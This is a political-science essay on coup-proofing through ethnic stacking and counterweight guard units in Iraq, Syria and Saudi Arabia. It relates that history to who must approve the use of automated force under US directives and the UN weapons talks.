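# Coup-proofing by ethnic stacking and guard units, and what it implies for human approval of automated force

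## Coups, refusals and the people who must consent to force

Political scientists call the measures a regime takes to prevent a military coup "coup-proofing". A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state apparatus, usually soldiers, to remove the ruler and take power. Rulers in Iraq, Syria, Saudi Arabia and many other countries have tried to prevent coups by filling their security forces with relatives, co-religionists or fellow tribesmen, and by building guard units to keep the regular army in check. The research on these measures is about human soldiers, but it also bears on armed drones and robots. A force with few soldiers may still include people who must agree to its use, and a ruler can choose those people for loyalty, just as he chooses his generals.

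### Command on paper and command in fact

Even a ruler who is commander-in-chief by law needs a general, a colonel and a private with a rifle to each carry out his order to clear a city square. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how AI could loosen people's hold over economies, cultures and states, argues that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security apparatus. The paper derives two limits on government from this. First, if a government antagonizes its police, spies and soldiers too far, or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, they may overthrow it or stand by while others do. Second, a whole security organization, or one person in it, can use their discretion and decline to follow an order.

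These limits involve two dangers to the ruler that are easy to confuse. In a coup, subordinates act against him. Defection means that soldiers or officers refuse to carry out his orders, whether by deserting, standing aside or changing sides. A garrison that stays in its barracks while a crowd storms the palace has defected rather than staged a coup, although the ruler is deposed in either case.

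Coups and defections also require very different things of the people involved. Coup plotters need secrecy, a plan and usually troops close to the seat of power, and they can expect prison or worse if too few others join them. A soldier who defects may need no plan at all, because he can aim over people's heads or pretend not to hear the radio.

A measure can deter coups without making soldiers more willing to fire on protesters. Suppose a ruler stations a well-armed guard division between the army's barracks and his palace. Officers who had been considering a coup now expect a battle, so they drop the idea. A year later, protesters fill a provincial city, and the ruler orders the local garrison to shoot. The guard division is three hundred kilometres away, and the garrison's conscripts, some of whom have cousins in the crowd, stay indoors. The ruler may fall even though the guard deterred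 the coup.

The best-known inventory of coup-proofing measures is that of Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-proofing*, a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria by an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It has five elements:

- Special loyalties: the ruler gives sensitive posts to people bound to him by family, tribe or sect.
- Parallel forces: he creates a second military alongside the regular one.
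- Security agencies: several of them, with overlapping duties, watch the army and one another.
- Technical skill: he encourages expertise in the regular army, which the country still needs against foreign enemies.
- Money: he funds the parallel forces and the agencies well enough to keep them going.

Quinlivan adds that redirecting resources in this way reduces the state's military power. His list covers defences against coups. Separate evidence is needed to show whether any of them also makes men fire on a crowd.

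### From many refusals to a few

Automated force means armed drones, robots or other weapon systems that carry out military or police tasks without a soldier at each weapon. The category includes more than the "killer robots" of diplomatic debate, which News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) defines as weapons that, once a human has activated them, select a target and attack it without anyone approving the strike. It also includes remotely operated drones, even when the operator makes every such decision, because one person in a distant control room has replaced soldiers on the spot.

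The worry that autonomous weapons would free rulers from depending on soldiers is at least as old as the campaign against those weapons. In 2012 Tom Malinowski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, argued that tyrants cannot always count on human armies, because most people have limits that come from morality, empathy, loyalty to a community or fear of punishment. He named leaders who failed to take or keep power because their troops would not fire on their people: the communist plotters in Moscow in 1991, Slobodan Milosevic in Serbia, Hosni Mubarak in Egypt and Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali in Tunisia. He asked readers to imagine Syria's Bashar al-Assad with "an army that will never refuse an order", made up of autonomous drones programmed to hunt protest leaders or to fire on any gathering of more than five people.

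Malinowski's opinion piece lists its four cases in a single sentence, doesn't explain why the troops in each held back, and concerns a weapon that did not yet exist. The Moscow case is still useful because the plotters were the ones giving the orders, and the troops' refusal helped defeat the coup. Soldiers who can refuse orders can refuse them from anyone, so a force without that ability would serve a usurper as readily as a sitting ruler.

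Malinowski also warned that an unscrupulous government could switch off a weapon's ethical programming. He was answering the argument that machines would behave better than soldiers in war, because they never shoot out of panic or anger and engineers might program them to respect the Geneva Conventions. His answer matters more for repression than for war. The people who control a weapon's software can remove any refusal that engineers have built into it, and in the case Malinowski feared, those people work for the ruler.

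Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument to present-day AI and extend it. In their account, automation weakens both of the limits described above, the threat of overthrow and the discretion to refuse. It may also help a state predict unrest and shut it down before it pressures the government, which would make revolution less effective as a last resort. They note that automation would appeal to a government because AI systems, if successfully controlled, do not build independent power bases or challenge authority out of conviction. They are arguing about tendencies, and they offer no evidence from a force that has actually automated.

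Calling a drone force an army that never refuses is an overstatement, because people still have to fuel and load the drones and maintain their software, and any of them might walk out. But a mechanic who arms a drone may not know how it will be used, and a ruler with a stock of working drones can manage without him for a while. At the moment of use, the refusals that matter are those of people whose consent the system or the law requires.

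An approval seat is a post whose holder must consent before anyone uses automated force. The seats that together decide on a use of force make up an approval body. It might consist of a defence minister, a senior general and a legal adviser, each of whom has to sign. Packing means filling these seats with people the ruler expects to approve his orders.

A ruler can pack a small approval body with loyalists more easily than an army. A battalion sent to clear a square contains several hundred people who might hold their fire, too many for him to vet closely, whereas a drone squadron under a three-member approval body requires only three appointments. Proposals to distribute control of military AI respond to this concentration. However, nobody appears to have studied an approval body packed in this way, so extending the evidence on loyalist armies to loyalist approvers is an argument by analogy.

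### Must a human approve each use?

The argument assumes that automated force requires approval from people whose posts a leader could fill with loyalists. Whether it does depends on the rules. The United States has published the most detailed rules, and it also has large plans for the weapons themselves. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November 2026 that sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for a new four-star headquarters, meant to unite the military's scattered drone efforts, to reach initial operating capability.

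The governing text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited by its number, Directive 3000.09. Its central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". How much that demands depends on the type of weapon:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
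- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon that lets the operator step in and stop an engagement.

Only a semi-autonomous weapon requires a person to choose the target. A supervised weapon carries on unless its supervisor intervenes, whereas a rifle doesn't fire if the soldier holding it freezes or quietly decides to take no part. Much historical defection has consisted of standing aside in this way, which does not stop a supervised weapon.

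The directive does require senior officials' approval, but at an earlier stage. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon, two under secretaries of defense (for policy and for research and engineering) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before fielding, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. They approve a type of system for a set of missions, targets and environments, not individual strikes. Several classes of weapon are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming materiel, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

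The directive still requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended, and otherwise to break off or get further input. Somebody also has to activate the weapon, but one activation can cover many engagements, and the directive doesn't limit how many.

Much depends on the word "appropriate" in the directive, which is deliberately vague. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 US government white paper that calls the term flexible because no fixed level of human judgment suits every case. Human Rights Watch (2023) faulted the department for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it. The Pentagon official in charge of the policy acknowledged that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system, Breaking Defense reported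 in 2023.

American policy was moving further from case-by-case approval in 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes unpublished targeting doctrine from April. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, and contrasts them with current systems, in which humans initiate actions. A Pentagon official replied that the department keeps a human in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts may be accurate, since the doctrine concerns the future and the official described the present. But an assurance about present practice is weaker than a rule, and the directive contains no such rule.

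The directive is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. It is unclear whether the department has met that early September deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best guide. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee approved a draft in June that would write the review process into law. It would also require human supervision, which is not the same as consent, as well as means of intervention and records of how a system selected its targets. The draft's only categorical rule is a ban on using these technologies for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In the summer, it was uncertain whether the draft would pass.

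International law does not require human approval for each strike. The main forum for discussing rules on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. It has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but none on autonomous weapons. According to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), a group of government experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, which set out elements for a possible instrument but left its legal form open. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, then called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

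The treaty's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, agreed to something weaker. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. About a hundred states had wanted a binding treaty, but the convention decides by consensus. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding commitments, while LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), relaying the Guardian, puts more of the blame on Russian delaying tactics.

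Until then, the general law of war applies. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These duties govern how an attack is carried out but don't specify how many people must agree to it. A new protocol might not cover the case that worried Malinowski either. The convention covers armed conflict, including civil war since a 2001 amendment, which expressly excludes riots and similar internal disturbances. Directive 3000.09 binds the Defense Department but not the police.

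### Who the human must be

The rules give even less guidance on who should be chosen. The Department of Defense directive refers throughout to "commanders and operators". It requires the military services to certify that operators are trained in a system's capabilities and in exercising judgment, and it requires anyone who authorizes or directs the use of such a weapon to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. These standards cover competence and conduct, but the directive has no test of independence from the person giving the order, and it does not protect an operator who declines to activate a weapon from being replaced by one who will. The president fills the senior reviewers' posts with the Senate's consent, which is a check on packing those posts, but the directive itself does not provide that check.

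The June memorandum favours obedience. It directs the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command, which the White House defines as the properly designated succession of individuals through whom authority runs "to accomplish a lawful objective". The word "lawful" leaves room for refusal, but the definition does not specify who judges lawfulness.

The memorandum also rules out a refusal from outside the chain of command. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon, as Liang recounts, responded with coercive measures against the firm. The memorandum now requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. The military reason is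 obvious, since no army wants a supplier to be able to switch off its equipment in a war. But the same clause would mean that only people inside the government could decide to withhold the system.

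## Ethnic stacking: choosing armed men by kin, sect and tribe

When only members of the security forces can withhold force, a ruler has good reason to choose them carefully. Many rulers have used ethnic stacking, which means filling key posts or whole units with their own kin or members of their ethnic group, sect or tribe. Scholars use "ethnic" loosely here, to include religion, home region and blood ties. In Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mobutu Sese Seko held power for three decades, and by the end his kinsmen from Equateur made up almost 80% of the officer corps. The figure comes from the political scientist Emizet Kisangani, as cited in ADF's *Ethnic Stacking Fuels Coups* (2020), an article in a magazine on African security.

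### What counts as stacking

Stacking overlaps with patronage, the trade of jobs for support, but its purpose is different. A president who puts his cousin in charge of the post office is doing the family a favour and loses little if the cousin turns against him. If he gives the cousin the tank brigade outside the capital, he is staking his survival on the cousin's loyalty. Patronage also works on anyone willing to trade support for a job, whereas stacking relies on a trait that officers cannot easily acquire or give up. *The Ethnic Stacking in Africa Dataset* (Harkness 2022) uses the term "ascriptive identity" for an identity that people are born with or that others assign to them.

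A ruler can also inherit an army in which some groups are underrepresented. *Constructing Security* (Johnson 2013), a conference paper on why armies recruit some groups and avoid others, traces the shortage of Shia officers in Iraq to long before Saddam Hussein. The Ottomans filled the officer corps with fellow Sunnis, and the British also favoured Sunnis after a Shia rebellion. In 1958, officers who had invited Shia to join them overthrew the monarchy, yet only 20% of military academy graduates over the next five years were Shia, about a third of the Shia share of the population. Johnson attributes this mostly to a long lag in policy. A head count of officers therefore can't establish that a ruler has stacked his army. Showing that requires evidence of deliberate choice, such as purges, admission rules or a pattern in who gets sensitive commands.

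Colonial powers also chose soldiers by group. Quinlivan, who took his list of coup-proofing measures from Donald Horowitz's *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985), repeats Horowitz's remark that colonial powers had long recruited their forces on many of the same principles. Harkness argues in her earlier book, *When Soldiers Rebel*, that African leaders learned the practice from their colonial predecessors. But a ruler who stacks his army usually belongs to the group he favours and will share its fate, whereas a colonial governor was an outsider to the minority he armed and could go home.

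Cynthia Enloe's 1980 work, which Johnson builds on, covers both situations with the idea of an "ethnic security map". State leaders rank groups by how reliable they think each one is, then recruit from the top down until they have the men they need. Leaders can misjudge a group, and even more easily an individual.

### Why kin might stay loyal

Rulers choose armed men by kin, sect and tribe partly because they can find out more about them. Quinlivan uses the term "community of trust" for a group, bound by family, tribe or sect, whose members are willing to act together. A ruler can learn a lot about a young officer from his own village by asking the officer's uncles, who also have some influence over him. Such knowledge is especially valuable to conspirators, who can't recruit openly. Ibn Saud, the founder of Saudi Arabia, began his conquests with about sixty trusted men. The Baath Party,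 an Arab nationalist party that later took power in both Iraq and Syria, relied on family and tribal contacts in Iraq while it was working underground. After the Syrian Baathists came to power in 1963, newcomers entered the army because of "friendship, family relationship, and sometimes mere personal acquaintance", according to a party document that Quinlivan quotes. The drawback is that relatives can also use these ties to plot together.

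Shared benefits give favoured officers another reason to stay with the regime. In Syria, the Baathist officers who ran the country after 1963 built a secret network inside the army, and its members could expect promotions, money and comfortable postings. Bou Nassif, in *Coups, Coup-Proofing, and Regime Formation in Egypt and Syria*, repeats a former insider's account of military attachés in Paris who could not speak French and of healthy officers drawing generous salaries there on medical leave. These rewards went to loyal party officers rather than to one sect as such. A rival who takes over the treasury can offer the same rewards, which limits how well they secure loyalty.

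Fear of what their group would suffer if the ruler fell can keep officers loyal even without affection or pay. Bou Nassif describes this fear at work in Syria in the mid-1960s, when Amin al-Hafez, a Sunni president, was competing for control with officers from religious minorities. The most important of these were Alawites, members of a heterodox Muslim sect whose homeland lies near the Syrian coast. They knew they held far more posts than their numbers justified. If al-Hafez won, he would have to correct the imbalance and might reverse it. Most Alawite officers found that risk too big to accept, so even a major who disliked the Alawite generals had reason to back them.

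A group that has supplied a ruler's soldiers may expect violent revenge as well as lost jobs, whether or not most of its members had any part in the repression. Britain recruited Iraq's Assyrian Christians into a force that helped it control the country, and in the summer of 1933, after independence, Assyrians were massacred. In Uganda, Milton Obote drew his soldiers increasingly from the Langi and the allied Acholi. Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971, then massacred Langi and Acholi troops, as Harkness recounts.

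This fear gives a man a reason to keep his group in power, but not to keep a particular ruler, since another general from the same sect can promise the same protection.

### Iraq: from the home town outwards

The Baath took power in Iraq in two coups in July 1968. Three of the five members of its new leadership council came from Tikrit, a town north of Baghdad, and two of those three were related. Ahmad Hasan al-Bakr, president until 1979, and Saddam Hussein, who succeeded him, belonged to the same section of the al-Bu Nasir tribe. By Quinlivan's figures, the tribe accounts for about 0.1% of Iraqis.

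The party found this awkward, since it officially condemned tribalism as a leftover of colonial rule. In 1976 it banned public figures from using names that indicated their tribe, clan or home district, which made it harder for Iraqis to see how many of their leaders were Tikritis. Saddam did not need the names because the party kept files on every member's tribal ties. He used the files to put trusted associates in key positions and sideline men he suspected.

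After taking sole power in 1979, Saddam was more open about it. He married two of his daughters to important officials, much as earlier dynasties had done to seal alliances. By 1982, two years into the war with Iran, the regime had also widened its recruitment for the expanding Republican Guard, making a special effort to recruit from certain tribes, above all the Jubbur. After 1991, the tribal sheikhs, whom the early Baath had tried to weaken, publicly swore allegiance on behalf of their tribes and ran local militias for the regime.

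The regime also excluded groups it distrusted. Johnson reports that Sunni Arab tribes supplied most new officers through the 1970s and 1980s, and that Saddam purged or killed Kurdish officers over the years. The regime had reason to worry about the Kurds, because one of Iraq's five infantry divisions, which was largely Kurdish, had joined a rebellion that lasted most of the period from 1960 to 1975. It had less reason to suspect the Shia. Officials feared that they would side with Shia Iran, but most Shia civilians stayed loyal during the war, and Shia soldiers fought well.

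### Syria: purge after purge

French administrators in Syria between the world wars recruited from the Alawites, Druze, Ismailis, Christians and Kurds, and left the Sunni majority with very few officers. The army did not become ethnically stacked immediately after independence. For two decades, officers from these groups and the Sunni majority formed and broke alliances through a series of coups. When officers lost, the rest of their community's officers often fell with them. The Kurds lost their place after a coup in 1954. Early dictators also favoured particular groups. Bou Nassif mentions one who cultivated Circassians and Kurds and another who preferred Sunnis from the city of Hama.

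The Baathist coup of March 1963 changed the scale. A secret committee of officers had organized it. Its five founders were three Alawites (Mohammad Omran, Salah Jadid and Hafez al-Assad, the father of Bashar) and two Ismailis. In the years that followed, the committee and its successors remade the officer corps:

- After the 1963 coup they dismissed up to 700 officers, a disproportionate number of them Sunnis. Alawites made up at least half of the replacements, and some accounts put the share nearer 90%, including schoolteachers and poorly trained reservists.
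- After further coups and coup attempts in 1966 and 1968 they removed about 400 more, mostly Sunnis and Druze, and again the replacements were mainly Alawites.
- They posted Sunni officers away from Damascus and discriminated against Sunni applicants to the military academy.

The two rounds of dismissals removed about 1,100 officers from a corps that numbered around 3,000 in 1963. Bou Nassif notes that the Fifth and Seventieth Brigades, which mattered most in any coup, became especially Alawite. By 1965 Sunnis commanded only 25 to 30% of military units. Some companies were entirely Alawite, including their commanders.

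The minority coalition then shrank. A failed Druze coup in 1966 ended the prominence of Druze officers, and the suicide of a leading Ismaili officer in 1969 marked the Ismailis' exit. When Hafez al-Assad pushed out Jadid in November 1970, Alawites held nearly all the main positions of power.

### Saudi Arabia: a family and its tribes

In Saudi Arabia the core group is a family, the al-Saud. They make up perhaps 0.2% of the population, too few to guard the state alone, so they have long drawn on the tribes of the Nejd, the central region that Ibn Saud conquered first. He bound these tribes to himself by war and by marriage. Sometimes he married the bereaved relatives of men he had defeated, which also let him watch his enemies.

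The Saudi National Guard chose its men partly by how their tribes had acted, since tribal membership alone did not prove loyalty. In 1929 the Ikhwan, Bedouin fighters who had helped Ibn Saud build his kingdom, rebelled because he wanted them to stop raiding across the new borders. Many tribes stood by him, and he won. Decades later the Guard was still recruiting from those tribes, while the regular army drew heavily on the Hejaz, a region Ibn Saud had taken from another king. Siding with the king in a civil war, when a tribe could have done otherwise, was better evidence of loyalty than genealogy.

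Quinlivan adds that the loyalty of tribal Saudis rests on personal bonds with the royal family, and that only Saudis outside the tribes see their relation to the rulers as citizenship. The rulers may therefore hesitate to enlarge an army of citizens, which he suggests is one reason neither the army nor the National Guard grew in the 1990s.

### How many men a group can supply

A ruler might like to fill his entire army from his own community, but there may not be enough of them. Quinlivan shows this with a short calculation. Alawites were about 12% of Syrians, or 120 in every 1,000 inhabitants. Men aged 20 to 39 made up 11.4% of the Syrian population. If Alawites have the same age structure as everyone else, the number of Alawite men of that age per 1,000 Syrians is

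120 × 0.114 ≈ 13.7.

This is the size of the force if every one of them serves, leaving none for civilian work. Adding all the men in their forties raises the figure to 18.4.

Whether that is enough depends on how restive the country is. The United States manages with slightly more than two uniformed police officers per 1,000 people, and an Alawite force at that ratio would take roughly one in seven of the sect's younger men. Quinlivan estimates that a state in severe internal conflict may need as many as 20 members of the security forces per 1,000 people, the level in Northern Ireland. The Alawites can't reach that level alone if the whole population is counted. An Alawite force might not have to police the Alawites, however, and leaving them out of the count brings the ratio to about 15.6 per 1,000 with all the younger men in uniform, or just under 21 with every man up to the age of 49.

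The same formula applies to the other groups for which Quinlivan gives population shares and age figures. All the shares are rough because the three governments treated population data as sensitive.

| Group | Share of population | Men aged 20–39 per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Saud family (Saudi Arabia) | 0.2% | 0.3 |
| Al-Bu Nasir tribe (Iraq) | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Alawites (Syria) | 12% | 13.7 |
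| Sunni Arabs (Iraq) | 20% | 27.8 |

Only Iraq's Sunni Arabs had enough men to hold down a country in revolt, and they would have needed to commit nearly three-quarters of their younger men. They were also far from being a single group whose members all trusted one another. The groups that Saddam or the Saudi king knew best were too small to staff even a peacetime police force.

Building large units for war raises a separate problem because it depends on the absolute size of the group. Suppose a ruler wants 10,000 men from one community for the lower ranks of a division. In Iraq, men aged 20 to 39 were 13.9% of the population, so the community would need about 72,000 people (10,000 ÷ 0.139), even if it sent every man of that age. At 0.1% of the population, the al-Bu Nasir would number 72,000 only if Iraq had about 72 million people, several times its population in the 1990s.

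A large force must therefore admit outsiders, and the ruler has to decide where to put them. Quinlivan found that the regimes in all three countries reserved coup-critical posts, those whose holders could make or stop a coup, for their closest community and applied looser standards everywhere else. For example, the commander of a brigade near the palace had to be a relative, while almost anyone could drive a lorry on the border.

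Iraq needed more and more soldiers during its war with Iran. The army eventually quadrupled its active strength, which it could do only by inducting large numbers of Shia. After heavy setbacks, Saddam also promoted on merit, and several Shia reached high rank, but none got the top command of any branch. When the war ended, he went back to recruiting officers by group. Just before the American invasion of 2003, only 13% of officers were Shia, though the army still conscripted Shia as ordinary soldiers. Johnson infers that the regime was more willing to risk defection among enlisted men than among officers.

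### Counting stacked armies

Most of what scholars know about stacking comes from histories of single countries, which for a long time were their only source. Governments rarely publish the ethnic make-up of their armies. After the Biafran war, for example, the Nigerian army reduced soldiers' first names to initials on their uniforms, because a first name can reveal a soldier's religion or ethnic group. Johnson's survey of the literature found more than 60 articles and chapters on 28 countries, but nearly half were about five of them (Lebanon, Israel, South Africa, India and the United States). The gaps aren't random, because governments are least likely to publish the ratio when it is embarrassingly skewed.

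Two datasets have since made comparison possible. *The Security-Force Ethnicity (SFE) Project* (Johnson and Thurber, 2020) covers the Middle East from 1946 to 2013. It uses case studies and histories to code each ethnic group's level of participation in the military over time. The codes are ordinal, so they rank levels of participation but do not give exact percentages. Each group has one code for the officer corps and another for the rank and file, so the dataset can represent an army like Saddam's, with Shia conscripts under mostly Sunni officers. After using the data to examine coups and repression, Johnson and Thurber concluded that a group's place in the military needs to be treated separately from its inclusion in other state institutions, since a group may hold ministries without having any say over the army, or the reverse.

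Harkness's dataset covers every African country from independence to 2018, with information on 95.7% of leaders. She codes leaders rather than groups, and records how far down the ranks the stacking went, which kind of identity it used and whether the leader built separate paramilitary units from his own group. According to *Ethnic stacking keeps dictators in power* (2021), an account of the results by her university, St Andrews, 32.1% of African leaders stacked their security institutions. The practice was almost absent under leaders of consolidated electoral democracies. In 89% of stacking cases the leader used his broad ethnic group, in 39.6% a regional identity and in 15.1% a narrower group within his own. These shares add up to more than 100% because one leader could use several identities.

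The account also compares how long leaders lasted. The rows below sort them in several ways, so a leader can appear more than once.

| Practice | Average time in office (months) |
|---|---|
| No stacking | 71.5 |
| Stacked the military only | 111.2 |
| Created and personally controlled paramilitary units from own group | 147.7 |
| Stacked the highest ranks only | 132.1 |
| Stacked the whole officer corps | 111.1 |
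| Stacked down to the rank and file | 97.0 |
| Stacked by a group narrower than the ethnic group | 186.1 |

These averages fit the idea that putting a few close kin in the right posts protects a ruler better than stacking the whole army. The university likewise describes stacking as most successful when leaders use it minimally.

The figures alone don't establish that conclusion. Leaders who did not stack include elected presidents who left when their terms ended, and their short tenures are not evidence about coups. Long tenure also gives leaders time to build a paramilitary force, which takes years. A leader whom soldiers remove after eighteen months may never be counted among those who built one, even if he planned to. A president who extends the stacking down to the privates may be doing so because his hold on power is already weak.

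### When the fear of coups comes first

That last possibility affects nearly all research on the subject. Rulers stack their armies because they fear coups, so stacking and coups tend to occur in the same places even if stacking makes coups less likely.

Comparing regimes that stack their armies with regimes that don't can be badly misleading. In an invented example, one ruler faces a 20% chance of a coup each year and cuts it to 10% by stacking his army. His neighbour, whose risk was only ever 5%, leaves his officers alone. A researcher who compares the two afterwards finds twice the coup risk in the stacked regime and may conclude that stacking causes coups, although it halved the first ruler's risk.

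Syria's chronology shows that coups led to stacking. The purges of Druze and Sunni officers in 1966 and 1968 followed their failed coup attempts, and each purge made room for more Alawites. A table of only the number of coups in the 1960s and the share of Alawite officers at the end of the decade would show the two together, but not which came first.

The bias can also go the other way. Harkness cites a finding by the political scientist Jun Koga Sudduth that leaders at high risk of overthrow often hold back from coup-proofing, because a purge might provoke the coup they fear. If so, the rulers who stack are often those who already feel fairly safe, and their survival makes stacking look more effective than it is. In 1963 the Baathist officers in Damascus were too weak to seize power alone, so they took it together with supporters of the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. They waited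 weeks, until they held enough of the fighting units, before throwing their allies out.

Stacking can also cause coups, when soldiers who expect to lose their places stage one before they are removed. Because causation can run in all these directions, a raw correlation between stacking and coups, positive or negative, is hard to interpret.

Quinlivan's cases have a related weakness. He chose three regimes that had lasted, those of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, and treats their survival as the essential demonstration that their coup-proofing succeeded. A fair test would include stacked regimes that fell. Syria's record appears to support him, since he counts fifteen successful coups there between 1949 and 1970, and Hafez al-Assad was still in office in 1999. But his article also mentions other explanations for the decline of coups in leading Arab states by 1980, including officers' loss of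 prestige after military defeats, the failure of military governments to solve their countries' problems and the growing influence of civilian technocrats. Those changes could have made coups rarer even without ethnic stacking.

Better evidence would come from following the same country over time to establish whether recruitment changed before or after the danger did. Odlová (2026) continues work on the data in *The Ethnic Groups Military Recruitment Data*, treating a group's involvement in the military as evidence of its relationship with the state. But more data on who serves can't by itself show how afraid a ruler was when he chose them.

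### Relatives who turned

Kinship did not guarantee loyalty in Saddam Hussein's Iraq. In August 1995, two officials who were married to Saddam's daughters fled to Jordan with their wives. They were Hussein Kamel, who had run the country's weapons programmes, and his brother. The brothers returned to Iraq early the next year, and their own clan killed them within days.

All three sources of loyalty were present in this case. Saddam knew the two men intimately, they had profited from his rule, and they had plenty to fear from his enemies, yet they still defected. Their high positions had given them something to lose in family quarrels that an unknown colonel from Basra would never have been part of. The defection did not bring down the regime, which was still in power when Quinlivan wrote about it. He compares the excitement over the defection to other reports in which Saddam's opponents took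 family feuds as signs that his support was crumbling.

Syria's Alawite officers fought one another for power despite their shared sect. The committee's three Alawite founders, Omran, Jadid and Assad, had also belonged to the same party and conspired together. Omran broke with the other two and sided with the party's civilians. Jadid and Assad then fought for control of the state. Another Alawite officer, Izzat Jadid, tried to reconcile them by arguing that quarrels among Alawites were against the sect's interest, but he failed. Assad took power in a coup in 1970. An assassin killed Omran in Lebanon in 1972, and many people believe that Assad gave the order. Bou Nassif adds that Alawite officers whose patron lost one of these struggles lost their posts too, though many returned to service after pledging themselves to Assad. Most of them could change patrons and still support Alawite control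 of the army, which they most feared losing.

Nasser had no sect of his own to draw on in Egypt, so he relied on friendship and had his lifelong friend Abdel Hakim Amer made commander of the armed forces. Amer filled strategic positions with loyalists, which helped Nasser defeat his rivals in 1954. By 1962 those officers were loyal to Amer. When Nasser tried to limit Amer's influence, Amer resigned, and the senior commanders gathered in Cairo and threatened mutiny. Nasser had to take him back and make him vice president as well.

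## Counterweight guard units: checking one armed force with another

Nasser's trouble with Amer came from giving one friend control of the whole army. A ruler who fears the same outcome can divide his forces among separate organizations so that no single commander controls them all. He might build a counterweight guard unit, an armed force outside the regular chain of command meant to deter or fight disloyal army units. Political scientists call the broader practice of checking the army with guard units, militarized police or militias "counterbalancing". Rulers usually combine it with ethnic stacking, since a guard protects a ruler only if its members will fight for him.

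### What makes a guard a counterweight

Most rulers have bodyguards, elite regiments and police, but these are not necessarily counterweights. Bodyguards can protect a ruler from assassins but not from a company of tanks. Paratroopers and special forces may be the country's best soldiers, but they normally take orders from the general staff, so a general who joins a plot can bring them with him. Ordinary police, who meet the public every day, are the most likely to notice when unrest is turning into an insurrection, but they can't stop an armoured brigade.

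According to Quinlivan, a counterweight must be able to fight, and perhaps defeat, disloyal troops around the few places that matter most to the regime, so its barracks must be near those places. It doesn't have to match the army in size or be able to win a civil war. It needs the same equipment as regular units, because officers planning a coup will disregard a force without heavy weapons. It should report to the ruler through a channel other than the defence ministry. Its members need special ties to the regime, and they must believe that they could face the army.

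He adds that well-trained officers know how much force an attack requires. If they expect to have to defeat the guard, they will want several times its strength, so they have to bring more units into the plot, and each extra conversation gives the secret police another chance to hear of it. Suppose that every commander in a plot has to talk to every other, which means n(n − 1)/2 conversations among n commanders, and that each conversation has a 5% chance of leaking. Three commanders need 3 conversations and run a 14% risk of exposure (1 − 0.95³), while six need 15 and run a 54% risk. The 5% is invented, and real plotters may pass everything through one trusted man, but the example shows why competent officers might give up on a coup that reckless ones would try.

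Erica De Bruin, a political scientist who studies counterbalancing, uses a broader definition than Quinlivan's. In an interview with Hamilton College, she included presidential guards, militarized police and militias. Her crucial condition is that they report to the regime independently of the military and have access to the centres of power that a coup would target. A lightly armed militia in the capital could meet that condition and still fail Quinlivan's test. A force that meets either definition also gives the ruler somebody else to call on when the army refuses an order.

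Quinlivan's own three countries had heavily armed counterweights. He gives these figures for 1998:

| Country | Regular ground forces | Parallel forces |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 3 armoured, 3 mechanized and 12 infantry divisions | Republican Guard: 2 armoured, 3 mechanized and 1 infantry division; Special Republican Guard: 4 brigades; Special Forces: 2 brigades |
| Syria | 6 armoured and 3 mechanized divisions | Republican Guard: 1 division; Special Forces: 1 division |
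| Saudi Arabia | 3 armoured, 5 mechanized and 1 airborne brigade; Royal Guard regiment | National Guard: 3 mechanized and 5 infantry brigades |

Only the Saudi force had nearly as many brigades as the regular army. Syria's parallel forces had two divisions to the regular army's nine, but had the advantage of being next to Damascus.

### Iraq: a guard for the guard

The Baath Party built up two parallel forces after it took power in 1968. One was the Popular Army, a mass militia under party officials. It grew to perhaps 650,000 men during the war with Iran, but it had little training and few supporting weapons, and it frequently collapsed when the Iranians attacked. It could guard roads behind the front, but it was unlikely to deter a tank brigade commander from attempting a coup.

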